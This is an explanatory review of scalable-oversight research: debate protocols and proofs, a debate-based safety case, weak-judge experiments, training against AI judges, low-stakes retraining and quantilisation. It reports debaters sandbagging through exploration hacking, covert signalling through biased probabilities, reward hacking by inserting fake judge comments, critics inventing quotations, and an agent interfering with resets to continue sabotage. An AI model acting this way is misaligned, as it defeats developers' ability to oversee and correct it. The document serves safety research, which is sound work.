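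The guarantee has demanding conditions. With three levels and $\rho=4$, debate gives correct answers to 95% of questions if the debaters reach a suitable equilibrium. But Alice must have a stable argument whose parts she can answer for all but about one question in 25,600. The computation Bob needs also includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts. This factor is about a billion when $q$ is 10. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on new proofs of this kind.

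If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. This protects the judge but reduces the range of questions that debate can answer. The protection also holds only on average over many questions.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol with a guarantee for each question. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a part of it to debate further. For example, Alice might falsely claim that most of 99 papers support a result. If she says that 66 do, she must be lying about at least 17 of them, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of catching a lie by picking one of the 66 at random. If she says that only 50 do, a single lie could decide the outcome, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so the protocol lets him reject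 the argument as too sensitive instead.

With $d$ levels, Bob's chance of catching a false claim in one debate is at least $1/\rho^d$. For $\rho=4$ and three levels, this bound is 1/64, so 293 debates give him at least a 99% chance of catching it at least once. If each claim had 99 parts, checking every leaf would take about 970,000 judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such questions if its only information about human judgement comes from asking questions.

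These theorems don't establish that the human judgements are true. Zhang and colleagues point out that formal work on debate has treated those judgements as correct by definition. Stability still helps when judges make mistakes, because 16 wrong verdicts among the 66 supporting papers wouldn't change the majority. But to rely on this, someone has to know that the judges made no more than 16 mistakes.

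### A safety case with an error rate above zero

AISI has worked out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. Developers then reset the datacentre. Their argument for the agent's safety would need four claims:

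1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best strategies available to them.
2. When the debaters use those strategies, the agent is wrong in at most a small share $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the agent's error rate below a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The sketch thus offers a bound on the share of errors, whereas Alexander asked for a classifier with possibly none. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.1%, an agent that took 10,000 actions could take about ten bad ones. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much harm as possible, so the fourth claim depends on a low-stakes setting, where a few bad actions can do only limited damage.

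The first claim could fail if a debater deliberately avoided a winning strategy so that training wouldn't reinforce it. For example, it might consistently withhold an argument to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and acknowledge that nobody knows how to rule it out.

To support the second claim, they imagine a procedure that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about every leaf. Debate is supposed to reach the same answers with a tiny fraction of the work. But even the full procedure could be wrong. For example, a debater might define a word differently in two branches, and judges who saw only single leaves might not notice.

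The procedure also needs accurate judges. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training but consider good human judgement one of the hardest parts of the safety case. Developers could run trial debates in mathematics, where they can check the answers, but people may make different mistakes on questions that nobody can check. During training, a model would simulate the human judges, which adds another source of error, and it might deliberately misrepresent them to help the agent.

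Correct verdicts don't remove every risk. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can win with accurate arguments while choosing which facts to mention and how to present them. In their model, the debater can pass on information about something unrelated to the question by slightly biasing each probability it reports, without losing. Each report reveals little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose comparing reports across several rounds to detect a persistent bias, which limits this particular strategy but requires extra checking.

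Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques. Among other improvements, they suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased.

### Letting a debater overrule the judge

In 2025, Irving, then at AISI, proposed a protocol of this kind. It assumes that judges are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob can choose up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any answers he likes.

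If the assumption is right, Bob can choose exactly the questions that judges get wrong, so he can correct every mistake that helps Alice. He can also overrule correct answers. Alice therefore wins only if her argument would survive changes to any set of answers Bob could choose. Irving's result applies to debaters with unlimited computing power, but real debaters could consider only sets of questions they can describe efficiently.

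Suppose a claim is true if most of 999 studies support it, and $\varepsilon$ is 5% of those studies, so Bob can overrule 49 judgements. If judges find that 600 studies support the claim, he can reduce the number to 551, which is still a majority. If they find 540, he can reduce the number to 491, which is no longer a majority, and Alice loses.

A long chain of reasoning is much harder to defend. Suppose an argument has $m$ essential steps and Alice supports each one with $k$ separate questions, all of which the judges answer in her favour. Bob can overrule $\varepsilon mk$ answers in total, and he needs about half the answers on one step to break the chain. Alice is safe if

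$$\varepsilon mk < \frac{k}{2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m < \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, the chain must have fewer than 500 steps, however many questions support each one, because Bob can concentrate his changes on the weakest point. When errors were random, five votes per step were enough for 1,000 steps.

In these examples, $\varepsilon$ is the judges' error rate on the questions that the argument uses. Irving warned that an error rate measured on ordinary questions could be very different. Suppose judges are wrong on 0.1% of ordinary questions, and half of these errors are on a strange topic that they always get wrong. That topic makes up only 0.05% of ordinary questions, but training may teach debaters to steer every argument towards it. If a debate then asks 1,000 questions about the topic, the judges get them all wrong.

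In this situation, the outcome depends on how the protocol limits the answers Bob can overrule. If the limit is 0.1% of the questions in the debate, he can overrule only one answer out of 1,000, and Alice can win with a false claim. If the limit is 0.1% of ordinary questions, he can overrule all 1,000, because the whole topic falls within that limit. The false claim then fails, but so would a true claim that depended on the same topic.

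More generally, if debates make every type of question at most $c$ times as common as it is in ordinary use, the judges' error rate in debates is at most $c\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, this limit is 1% when $c$ is 10, but it reaches 100% when $c$ is 1,000 and so guarantees nothing. Developers can see which questions trained debaters ask, but they must still find out how often judges get those questions wrong, and check again whenever further training changes the debaters' behaviour.

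Bob can't write down his verdict on every possible question in advance, so Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy whether to overrule each answer. The copy returns to its saved state after every question, so its answers can't depend on earlier ones. Developers can test it on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many answers. By the rule of three, if it overruled none in 3,000 questions, they could be 95% confident that it overrules fewer than 0.1%. But the copy would have to know in advance how to handle a huge range of questions, which Irving thought could be very hard.

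One commenter asked how anyone could determine $\varepsilon$ without known correct answers to compare with the judges' answers. Irving replied that a team of experts with more time could sometimes provide more accurate answers. Those answers would give developers some information about $\varepsilon$ if they knew which distribution of questions to sample. Alternatively, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the protocol stopped producing useful work, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest $\varepsilon$ at which the protocol still produces useful work, but the judges' real error rate could be higher.

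The commenter also offered a pessimistic analogy, but questioned its relevance. It replaces the human judge with an oracle that always gives the right answer about whether a computer program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program stops, and Bob can overrule the oracle on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all possible programs. The answers that bear on this program are a tiny part of the total, so Bob can overrule all of them. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

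The analogy is convincing for questions that depend on a narrow body of evidence. For example, a claim about whether a new AI system is hiding its goals might depend on a few unusual experiments, and Bob might be able to overrule them all. But a claim about a common drug might draw on hundreds of trials and many kinds of ordinary medical knowledge, so he couldn't overrule enough of it to win.

### Checking a single system

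If an argument's conclusion holds even when some human answers are wrong, a second debater may not be necessary. Chen and colleagues study computations whose result stays the same when up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the human answers change. One AI system performs the computation and claims a result. If the result is false, more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers it used must be wrong, so a checker can look for errors by checking randomly chosen answers. The chance that $k$ random checks find no error is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, so with $\varepsilon$ at 5%, 59 checks give at least a 95% chance of finding one. The full protocols must also check that the system asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly. If a result depends on every answer being right, no efficient check of this kind is possible in general, just as testing a sample of inputs can't rule out a single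 bad one. Chen and colleagues suggest making a task less sensitive to wrong answers by asking several people or rephrasing questions, which again helps only with random errors.

A dishonest system might adapt its answers to the checks it has already seen. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* by returning the system to a saved state before each question. The guarantee fails if the system can store information somewhere the checker doesn't reset.

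In their test, the computations made up to about 67 million calls to an image classifier that served as the judge. The checker used a median of about 76 calls and had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. By the formula above, 76 independent checks would make the chance that low only if a false result needed wrong answers to about 31% of the calls. The test shows that checking can take very few calls when a computation tolerates many errors, but it doesn't show how many real research questions have that tolerance.

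Zhang and colleagues consider mistakes by the person doing the checking. Suppose a false claim passes a check with probability $q$ when the person carries it out correctly, and the person does so with probability $c$. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

$$\bar q = 1-c(1-q)$$

After $n$ such checks, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most $\bar q^{\,n}$. But more checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the AI system answers each question adequately with probability $a$, the chance that a true claim passes all $n$ checks is only guaranteed to be at least $(ac)^n$.

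In one example, a person can check the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) by redoing the whole multiplication, or by using a random test that is easier to carry out but misses an error up to half the time. The person does the full multiplication correctly about 93.8% of the time, so they could accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. They carry out each random test correctly about 99.1% of the time. Running five tests reduces the chance of accepting a wrong product to at most 3.3%, and a correct product passes at least 91% of the time. These reliability figures are assumptions, and with a somewhat easier multiplication the full check would also have met the example's targets.

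Another example shows how quickly the number of checks can rise. A conference schedule must meet 100 requirements, and a bad schedule may fail just one of them. For each check, the organiser picks a requirement at random and judges it correctly 90% of the time. Reducing the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5% takes 332 checks, and a good schedule then has almost no guaranteed chance of passing them all. Even with 99.9% reliability, the organiser needs 299 checks, and a good schedule's guaranteed chance of passing them all is only about 74%.

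Nobody has yet measured whether people can do such checks reliably enough. Zhang and colleagues point out that measuring an average success rate wouldn't be enough, because a dishonest system could give accurate information in the form people find hardest to check.

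## How well do weaker judges supervise stronger models in experiments?

Researchers can test oversight methods on questions whose answers they already know. They show a weaker judge, human or machine, the arguments of a stronger model and count how often the judge reaches the right verdict. They usually compare a method with consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for one answer. In many studies, researchers make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it scores 50%. In open consultancy, the model defends whichever answer it prefers, so a judge who always agrees with it is right as often as the model, which is a much harder baseline to beat.

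### Debates about a hidden text

In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate helped judges more than consultancy did. *Confirmation bias* reports that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

Some experiments compared debate with a very weak baseline. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, researcher Julian Michael says that the AI judge in one early experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If it did so whether the consultant was right or wrong, it was right only half the time overall. Michael's group then used a better-calibrated judge and trained models to debate against themselves. Debate still had an advantage, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that the training raised the judge's accuracy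 by four percentage points.

When a judge can't see the text, a debater can help just by quoting it. Quoting doesn't help a judge who can see everything but can't follow it. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, included tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where the judge could see all the material. On these tasks, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

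### Human judges

*Confirmation bias* tested two simple methods against open consultancy. In one study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They could question a chatbot they knew was usually right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the chatbot's answer. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, which wasn't clearly better than the others' 69%. The arguments did help on questions the chatbot got wrong, where oversight matters most, but this finding comes from an exploratory analysis.

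In the other study, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and researched each one online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received its suggestions for what to look up. That half got 73% right, the other half got 74%, and ten people who worked without any AI help got 73%. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of those who earned a bonus for each correct verdict.

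In a more encouraging 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people using a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses the data and finds that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Some of the benefit may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and trusting the chatbot when they didn't. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything its judges know. The researchers who did the reanalysis caution that their own results cover only simple methods and are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general.

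Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested full debates in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each to argue about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one case, and about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant assigned to each side equally often, accuracy did not really change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The best result, 65.3%, came from weighted votes among several judges, who had started at 45.8%.

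Debate corrected some false beliefs, but single judges still got 42% of verdicts wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related claims, but the rise in accuracy on those, from 50.6% to 58.4%, wasn't statistically significant.

Most AI judges showed no comparable gain. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance.

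### Wider gaps in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on the difference in ability between the two sides. They tried many combinations of judges and debaters and gave each model a rating on the Elo scale used in chess. If the judge's rating is $E_J$ and the debaters' rating is $E_D$, the judge's chance of success is

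$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_D-E_J)/400}}$$

A judge rated 400 points lower therefore succeeds about 9% of the time. On three of four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. One reason is that a stronger debater also faces a stronger opponent.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how often a chain of supervisors would succeed. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next, and the chain fails if any step fails. Across a gap of 400 points in general ability, debate would succeed 51.7% of the time with the best number of steps. Three other tests, including one on finding backdoors in code, had estimated success rates between 9% and 14%. These rates would fall further for stronger systems. The researchers didn't run the whole chain, so they based the estimates on lines fitted to single-step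 results.

The questions also stayed equally hard as the models improved. *Confirmation bias* points out that better judges may simply have known more of the answers. If so, we can learn little from the results about whether judges could keep up on questions that get harder as the debaters improve.

### Critics as a source of training labels

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate could produce better labels for training. A stronger model answered each problem, and another copy of it, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, then labelled the answer correct or incorrect. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, all of which a program could check. In the baseline, open consultancy, the model defended its own answer without a critic.

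The paper gives each kind of error as a share of all answers. Dividing by the share of answers that were wrong gives the chance that the judge accepts a wrong answer:

| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Wrong answers accepted, no critic | Wrong answers accepted, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 49% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 70% | 47% |
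| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 61% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | about 38% | 43% |

The 38% is approximate because that test covered more problems than the others. With a critic, judges rejected at most about 5% of correct answers in every pair but the last, where they rejected about 12%.

Part of the critic's apparent benefit came from undoing the harm of a one-sided defence. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, without arguments, it accepted about 41% of wrong answers, fewer than it did after a debate. But it also rejected about a third of correct answers, a problem that debate largely fixed.

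Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only if it recognised wrong answers better than the judge did and the judge checked the critic's claims. Among the correct verdicts they reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 82% of cases without a critic but only 31% with one. In one debate, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrongly claimed, in a table of checks, that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

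How much debate helped also depended on the set-up. For the larger Qwen pair, debate raised the score by 14 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. The gain fell to 7 points when the judge was given simpler instructions, and to 2 points, which could be chance, when the judge was also replaced with a stronger model. In both cases, the gain shrank because the baseline score improved while the score with debate stayed about the same. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

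### What selection does to the error rates

Elasky and colleagues didn't train a model on these labels. If someone did, the judge's overall accuracy would matter less than how often it accepts wrong answers. Accepting a wrong answer would teach the model to produce more like it, while rejecting a correct one would only withhold a reward.

Let $a$ be the share of answers that are correct, $t$ the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

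$$\frac{(1-a)f}{(1-a)f+at}$$

For the larger Qwen pair with a critic, $a$ is 74%, $t$ is 95% and $f$ is 33%, so about 11% of accepted answers are wrong. On harder problems where only 10% of answers are correct, 76% of accepted answers would be wrong if $t$ and $f$ stayed the same. The true figure could be higher, since the judge would probably make more mistakes on harder problems.

Repeated attempts raise the risk further. If a system can't solve a problem and the judge has an independent one-in-three chance of accepting each wrong answer, five attempts give the system an 87% chance of getting at least one accepted.

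The judge's errors may also be concentrated in one kind of answer. If the judge always accepted wrong answers that came with a confidently worded table of checks, a system that learned to add such a table could get every wrong answer accepted.

Small tests also can't show that a judge's errors are rare. Each set of puzzle answers contained fewer than 50 wrong ones. Even if a judge had rejected them all, the rule of three would show only that it accepts fewer than about 7% of such answers.

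### Training against the judge

In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment used selection as a low-compute substitute for training. For each of 28 difficult questions, it generated 50 answers and 50 critiques of each answer, then used a weak judge's scores to choose the best of up to 20 answers. On programming problems, choosing by the judge's score alone raised the win rate but lowered accuracy, as in other cases of overoptimisation. Adding a critic prevented the drop in accuracy. Choosing the strongest critiques as well made no measurable difference, although the test could have missed a small effect. On formal mathematical proofs, adding a rebuttal lowered accuracy. Choosing from 20 answers is a weak search compared with training, so these results don't establish that a critic would keep working under stronger optimisation.

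In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

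In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In debate, the model also learned to play a critic who argued against the solution. The judge gave eight separate verdicts, and if six of them accepted the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability is more useful than the modest gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

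The baseline model learned the crude trick of adding comments to its solutions that were written as if by the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely its verdicts follow the truth. In the symbols used above, with $q$ for the share of all answers that the judge accepts, it equals

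$$(t-f)\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{q(1-q)}}$$

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge who accepts correct and wrong answers equally often scores 0. The score fell steadily in the baseline but held up much longer in debate. It combines two errors, accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones, so a stable score doesn't show how many wrong answers the judge still accepts.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained through debate will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a concurrent experiment in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

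Another test used a weaker judge, with its reasoning turned off and a limit of 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level with the normal judge, even though the solver's replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

When Kenton and colleagues cut the training data to a fifth, the model trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. The model trained on the judge's verdicts had a much smaller gap in reward between the two. The researchers infer that learning to exploit a judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics, perhaps because the same trick works on many questions.

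Answers that fool one AI judge can also fool others. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against AI judges that reason before answering learned to write adversarial answers that scored well with a separate "gold-standard" judge and on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark graded by AI. Checking the results with a second AI judge may therefore fail to reveal the problem.

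In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on prover–estimator debate, the protocol designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. The models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou argue that the theory describes an equilibrium that ordinary training doesn't reach. But their models had only about a billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so the models may have been too weak for the task.

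None of these training experiments used human judges. Carro and colleagues and *Confirmation bias* did test people, but the models they judged hadn't been trained to persuade them. People would probably make more mistakes when judging models trained on human verdicts.

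## Can a system be safe if its classifier still has failures?

Debate and adversarial training can make errors rarer, but nobody has eliminated them. Developers can also try to make the remaining errors matter less by limiting the damage from any one decision and how hard the system searches for high scores, or by making the system hold back when the classifier is unsure. They can also try to give the system goals that don't depend on a classifier's approval.

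### Low stakes and continued training

In 2021, Christiano suggested that alignment researchers start with low-stakes settings, where people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care instead about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. Developers can therefore wait until the system meets an unusual situation, label what it did and train on the result, rather than predict such situations in advance. The system may do badly for a while whenever its work changes, but retraining should correct it before the losses add up.

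Suppose the system makes $T$ decisions, one decision can cost at most $\rho$, and each decision affects the system's training only after a delay of $k$ decisions. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that does what people want, within

$$O(\rho k\sqrt T)$$

The $O$ means the formula leaves out a constant. If that constant is 1, and a purchasing agent can waste at most £100 per decision with a delay of ten decisions, the limit on its total loss is £100,000 over 10,000 decisions, or £10 each. Over a million decisions, the limit is £1 million, or £1 each. The limit on the total keeps growing, but the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

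The square root comes from online learning, the theory of systems that learn while they work. Suppose there is no delay, and after each decision the developers adjust the system's settings in the direction that would have reduced its latest loss. If $\eta$ sets the size of these adjustments, the extra loss is at most

$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2T}{2}$$

Here $D$ is the distance from the starting settings to the best ones, and $G$ is the steepest rate at which the loss can change with the settings. The first term is large when $\eta$ is small, because the system learns slowly, and the second is large when $\eta$ is large, because the system adjusts too much after each decision. The total is smallest at $\eta=D/(G\sqrt T)$, where it equals $DG\sqrt T$. The proof requires a convex loss, which roughly means a loss with a single valley and no separate dips where learning could get stuck.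 Neural networks don't meet this condition, but Christiano expected a similar bound to hold for them in practice.

The value of $\rho$ must include later consequences. A command that switches off retraining may do no harm at first, but it prevents developers from correcting any later mistake. If one decision could bankrupt a company worth £1 billion, retraining the system afterwards wouldn't help, and the formula guarantees nothing because it allows a loss of £1 trillion over 10,000 decisions.

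A limit on total losses also allows errors to cluster, so a good record doesn't guarantee that the next few decisions will be good. If the purchasing agent's losses so far are £100,000 below the limit, it could make 1,000 of the worst possible decisions in a row without exceeding the limit.

Low stakes don't remove the need for good labels. Christiano pointed out that a society with many safeguards against sudden change could still deteriorate in thousands of small steps if people didn't understand what its AI systems were doing. Buhl and colleagues allow for this with a second term. If a share $\varepsilon'$ of decisions stays wrong however long training continues, the bound becomes

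$$O(\rho k\sqrt T+\rho\varepsilon'T)$$

If $\varepsilon'$ is 0.1% for the purchasing agent, the second term is £100,000 after a million decisions, which is a tenth of the first term. The two terms are equal after 100 million decisions, and beyond that the second term, which comes from persistent errors, is larger. The average loss never falls below 10p per decision.

Developers can sometimes keep the stakes low by restricting what a system can do. In the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, developers must show that sabotaging the research would take more bad actions than the agent's error rate allows. Suppose effective sabotage takes 50 bad actions and the error rate allows only about ten per run. Five runs would still be enough if the agent could continue a plan from one run to the next. Developers would reset the offline datacentre after each run to prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues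 acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset. Separate runs might also coordinate without exchanging messages, because the same system would make the same choices in each.

Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't operate in low-stakes settings. The safety case would then lose two of its four claims, because developers could no longer correct the system after its mistakes, and a few bad actions could cause a disaster. One of their two tentative ideas is to apply the equivalent of continued training to proposed actions before they take effect. This would help the system adapt to new situations safely, but a single bad proposal that the judges approved could still be catastrophic.

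The other idea is that the evidence developers need for low-stakes settings might also help in high-stakes ones. For example, a method for finding situations where a model misbehaves could supply realistic training examples. Buhl and colleagues also think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes about severe harms, so that the remaining errors would be unimportant. But a deliberate search still found passages with gruesome deaths that Redwood's classifier accepted, which is a reason to doubt this. Human judges may do better, but someone would have to test them against a comparable search.

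### Choosing from the best ordinary actions

If a stronger search finds more of a classifier's errors, a developer can choose to search less. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a method called quantilisation, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Quantilisation starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation. The system ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one of those at random, with probability proportional to how common it was in the original distribution.

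Let $D(a)$ be the original probability of action $a$, and $Q(a)$ its probability after selection. Keeping only a fraction $q$ of the distribution means dividing the remaining probabilities by $q$ so that they add up to one. No action can therefore become more than $1/q$ times as likely. If action $a$ does hidden harm $c(a)$, which is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)c(a)\le\sum_a\frac{D(a)}{q}c(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb E_D[c]$$

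If an employee's actions do £2 of hidden harm on average, an action sampled from the 10% the classifier scores highest does at most £20 on average, and one sampled from the top 1% at most £200. These limits hold however badly the classifier scores the actions. The worst case occurs when all the harmful actions are among those with the highest scores.

The earlier example of answers that exploit a reward model is such a case. One ordinary answer in 10,000 has a true quality of −5 but a score of 10, while the reward model scores the rest correctly. With quantilisation, the results are:

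| Fraction kept ($q$) | Most an answer's probability can grow | Answers that exploit the error | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1× | 0.01% | 0.0 |
| 10% | 10× | 0.1% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 100× | 1% | 2.6 |
| 0.3% | 333× | 3.3% | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 1,000× | 10% | 2.6 |
| 0.01% | 10,000× | 100% | −5.0 |

Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar limit, since it can't make any answer more than $n$ times as likely. But quantilisation achieves a higher average score under the same limit. If the scores have no errors and follow a bell curve, the best of 100 answers averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, while a random answer from the top 1% averages 2.7. MIRI notes that no other method does better for the same limit on harm.

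The table also shows how much the results depend on $q$. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It may rise and then fall, as here, fall and then rise, or move in one direction throughout. Developers can locate a single peak fairly easily, but only if they can measure true quality. Otherwise, they have to choose $q$ from an estimate of how often ordinary actions do serious harm.

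Caution makes the system less useful because the limit applies to excellent actions as well as harmful ones. If employees would find an excellent solution only one time in a million, a system that samples from the top 1% finds it at most one time in 10,000. One critic considered the method a failure because picking from the top 1/1,024 of actions is like giving a perfect optimiser only ten yes-or-no choices. The comparison shows that the safety comes from giving up most of the search, though it doesn't refute the harm bound.

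Even a hundredfold increase in risk can be too much if the harm is catastrophic. Suppose an ordinary action has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster. Sampling from the top 1% could raise this to one in ten million, and a million such actions would then have up to about a 10% chance of causing a disaster.

Repeated selection can also multiply the risk. If a disaster requires ten particular steps in a row, and a person would take them all only once in a trillion attempts, choosing each step from the top 10% can make the sequence $10^{10}$ times as likely, raising its probability to as much as 1%. Choosing whole plans from the top 10% would limit the increase to tenfold, but developers would need a realistic distribution of whole plans. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

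*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when the score can also underrate actions. Suppose half of people's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half have a hidden harm of 1,000. People then do no net harm on average. But if the score ranks the harmful half higher, sampling from the top 50% causes a harm of 1,000 every time. The bound fails because the average for people's actions included large benefits that selection removed.

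More precisely, let $I$ be the hidden effect of an action, positive if good. If it averages at least $-k$ over ordinary actions (a different $k$ from the retraining delay) and is never above $c$, then

$$\mathbb E_Q[I]\ge-\frac kq-\frac{1-q}{q}c$$

When $k$ and $c$ are both 1 and $q$ is 1%, the guarantee allows an average hidden loss of 199 instead of 100. If $c$ has no limit, only imitating people without selection still has a guarantee.

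Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks. In one, a pinball program could score points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer was assumed not to want. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flawed score in all three tasks, and quantilisers did better than it in each. But quantilisers clearly beat plain imitation only in a task with a hopping robot. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. Selection also leaves less data to learn from. The system had recordings of 380 games, so the top 1% would contain only about four.

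*MONA* (2025) objects that developers would struggle to choose the right fraction and distribution. This seems to be the most serious problem for systems meant to surpass people. Human actions offer little guidance on tasks no person can do, and a distribution from another AI model would be safe only if that model rarely did harm.

### Caution about unfamiliar actions

Another option is to search widely but distrust high scores on unfamiliar actions. If $s$ is an action's score and $u$ the classifier's uncertainty about it, the system can choose the action with the highest

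$$s-\lambda u$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means more caution. With $\lambda=2$, an action with a score of 10 and an uncertainty of 4 ends up with 2. It loses to a familiar action with a score of 3 and an uncertainty of 0.2, which ends up with 2.6.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this idea to best-of-$n$ sampling. Its measure of uncertainty adapts random network distillation, a method that trains one network to predict the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The predictions are usually accurate on familiar inputs and inaccurate on unfamiliar ones. Researchers originally used the prediction error to reward an agent for exploring, but this paper uses it to lower an answer's score. The paper proves that lowering scores this way can improve on ordinary best-of-$n$ sampling in a simple mathematical model, which it presents as a way to build intuition, not as a realistic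 description of language models.

An uncertain system can also ask a person. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) starts from the premise that trial and error can't prevent catastrophe, because an agent can't know whether an untried action will be wonderful or disastrous. The agent therefore asks a mentor what to do when an input is unfamiliar, and otherwise relies on what it has learned.

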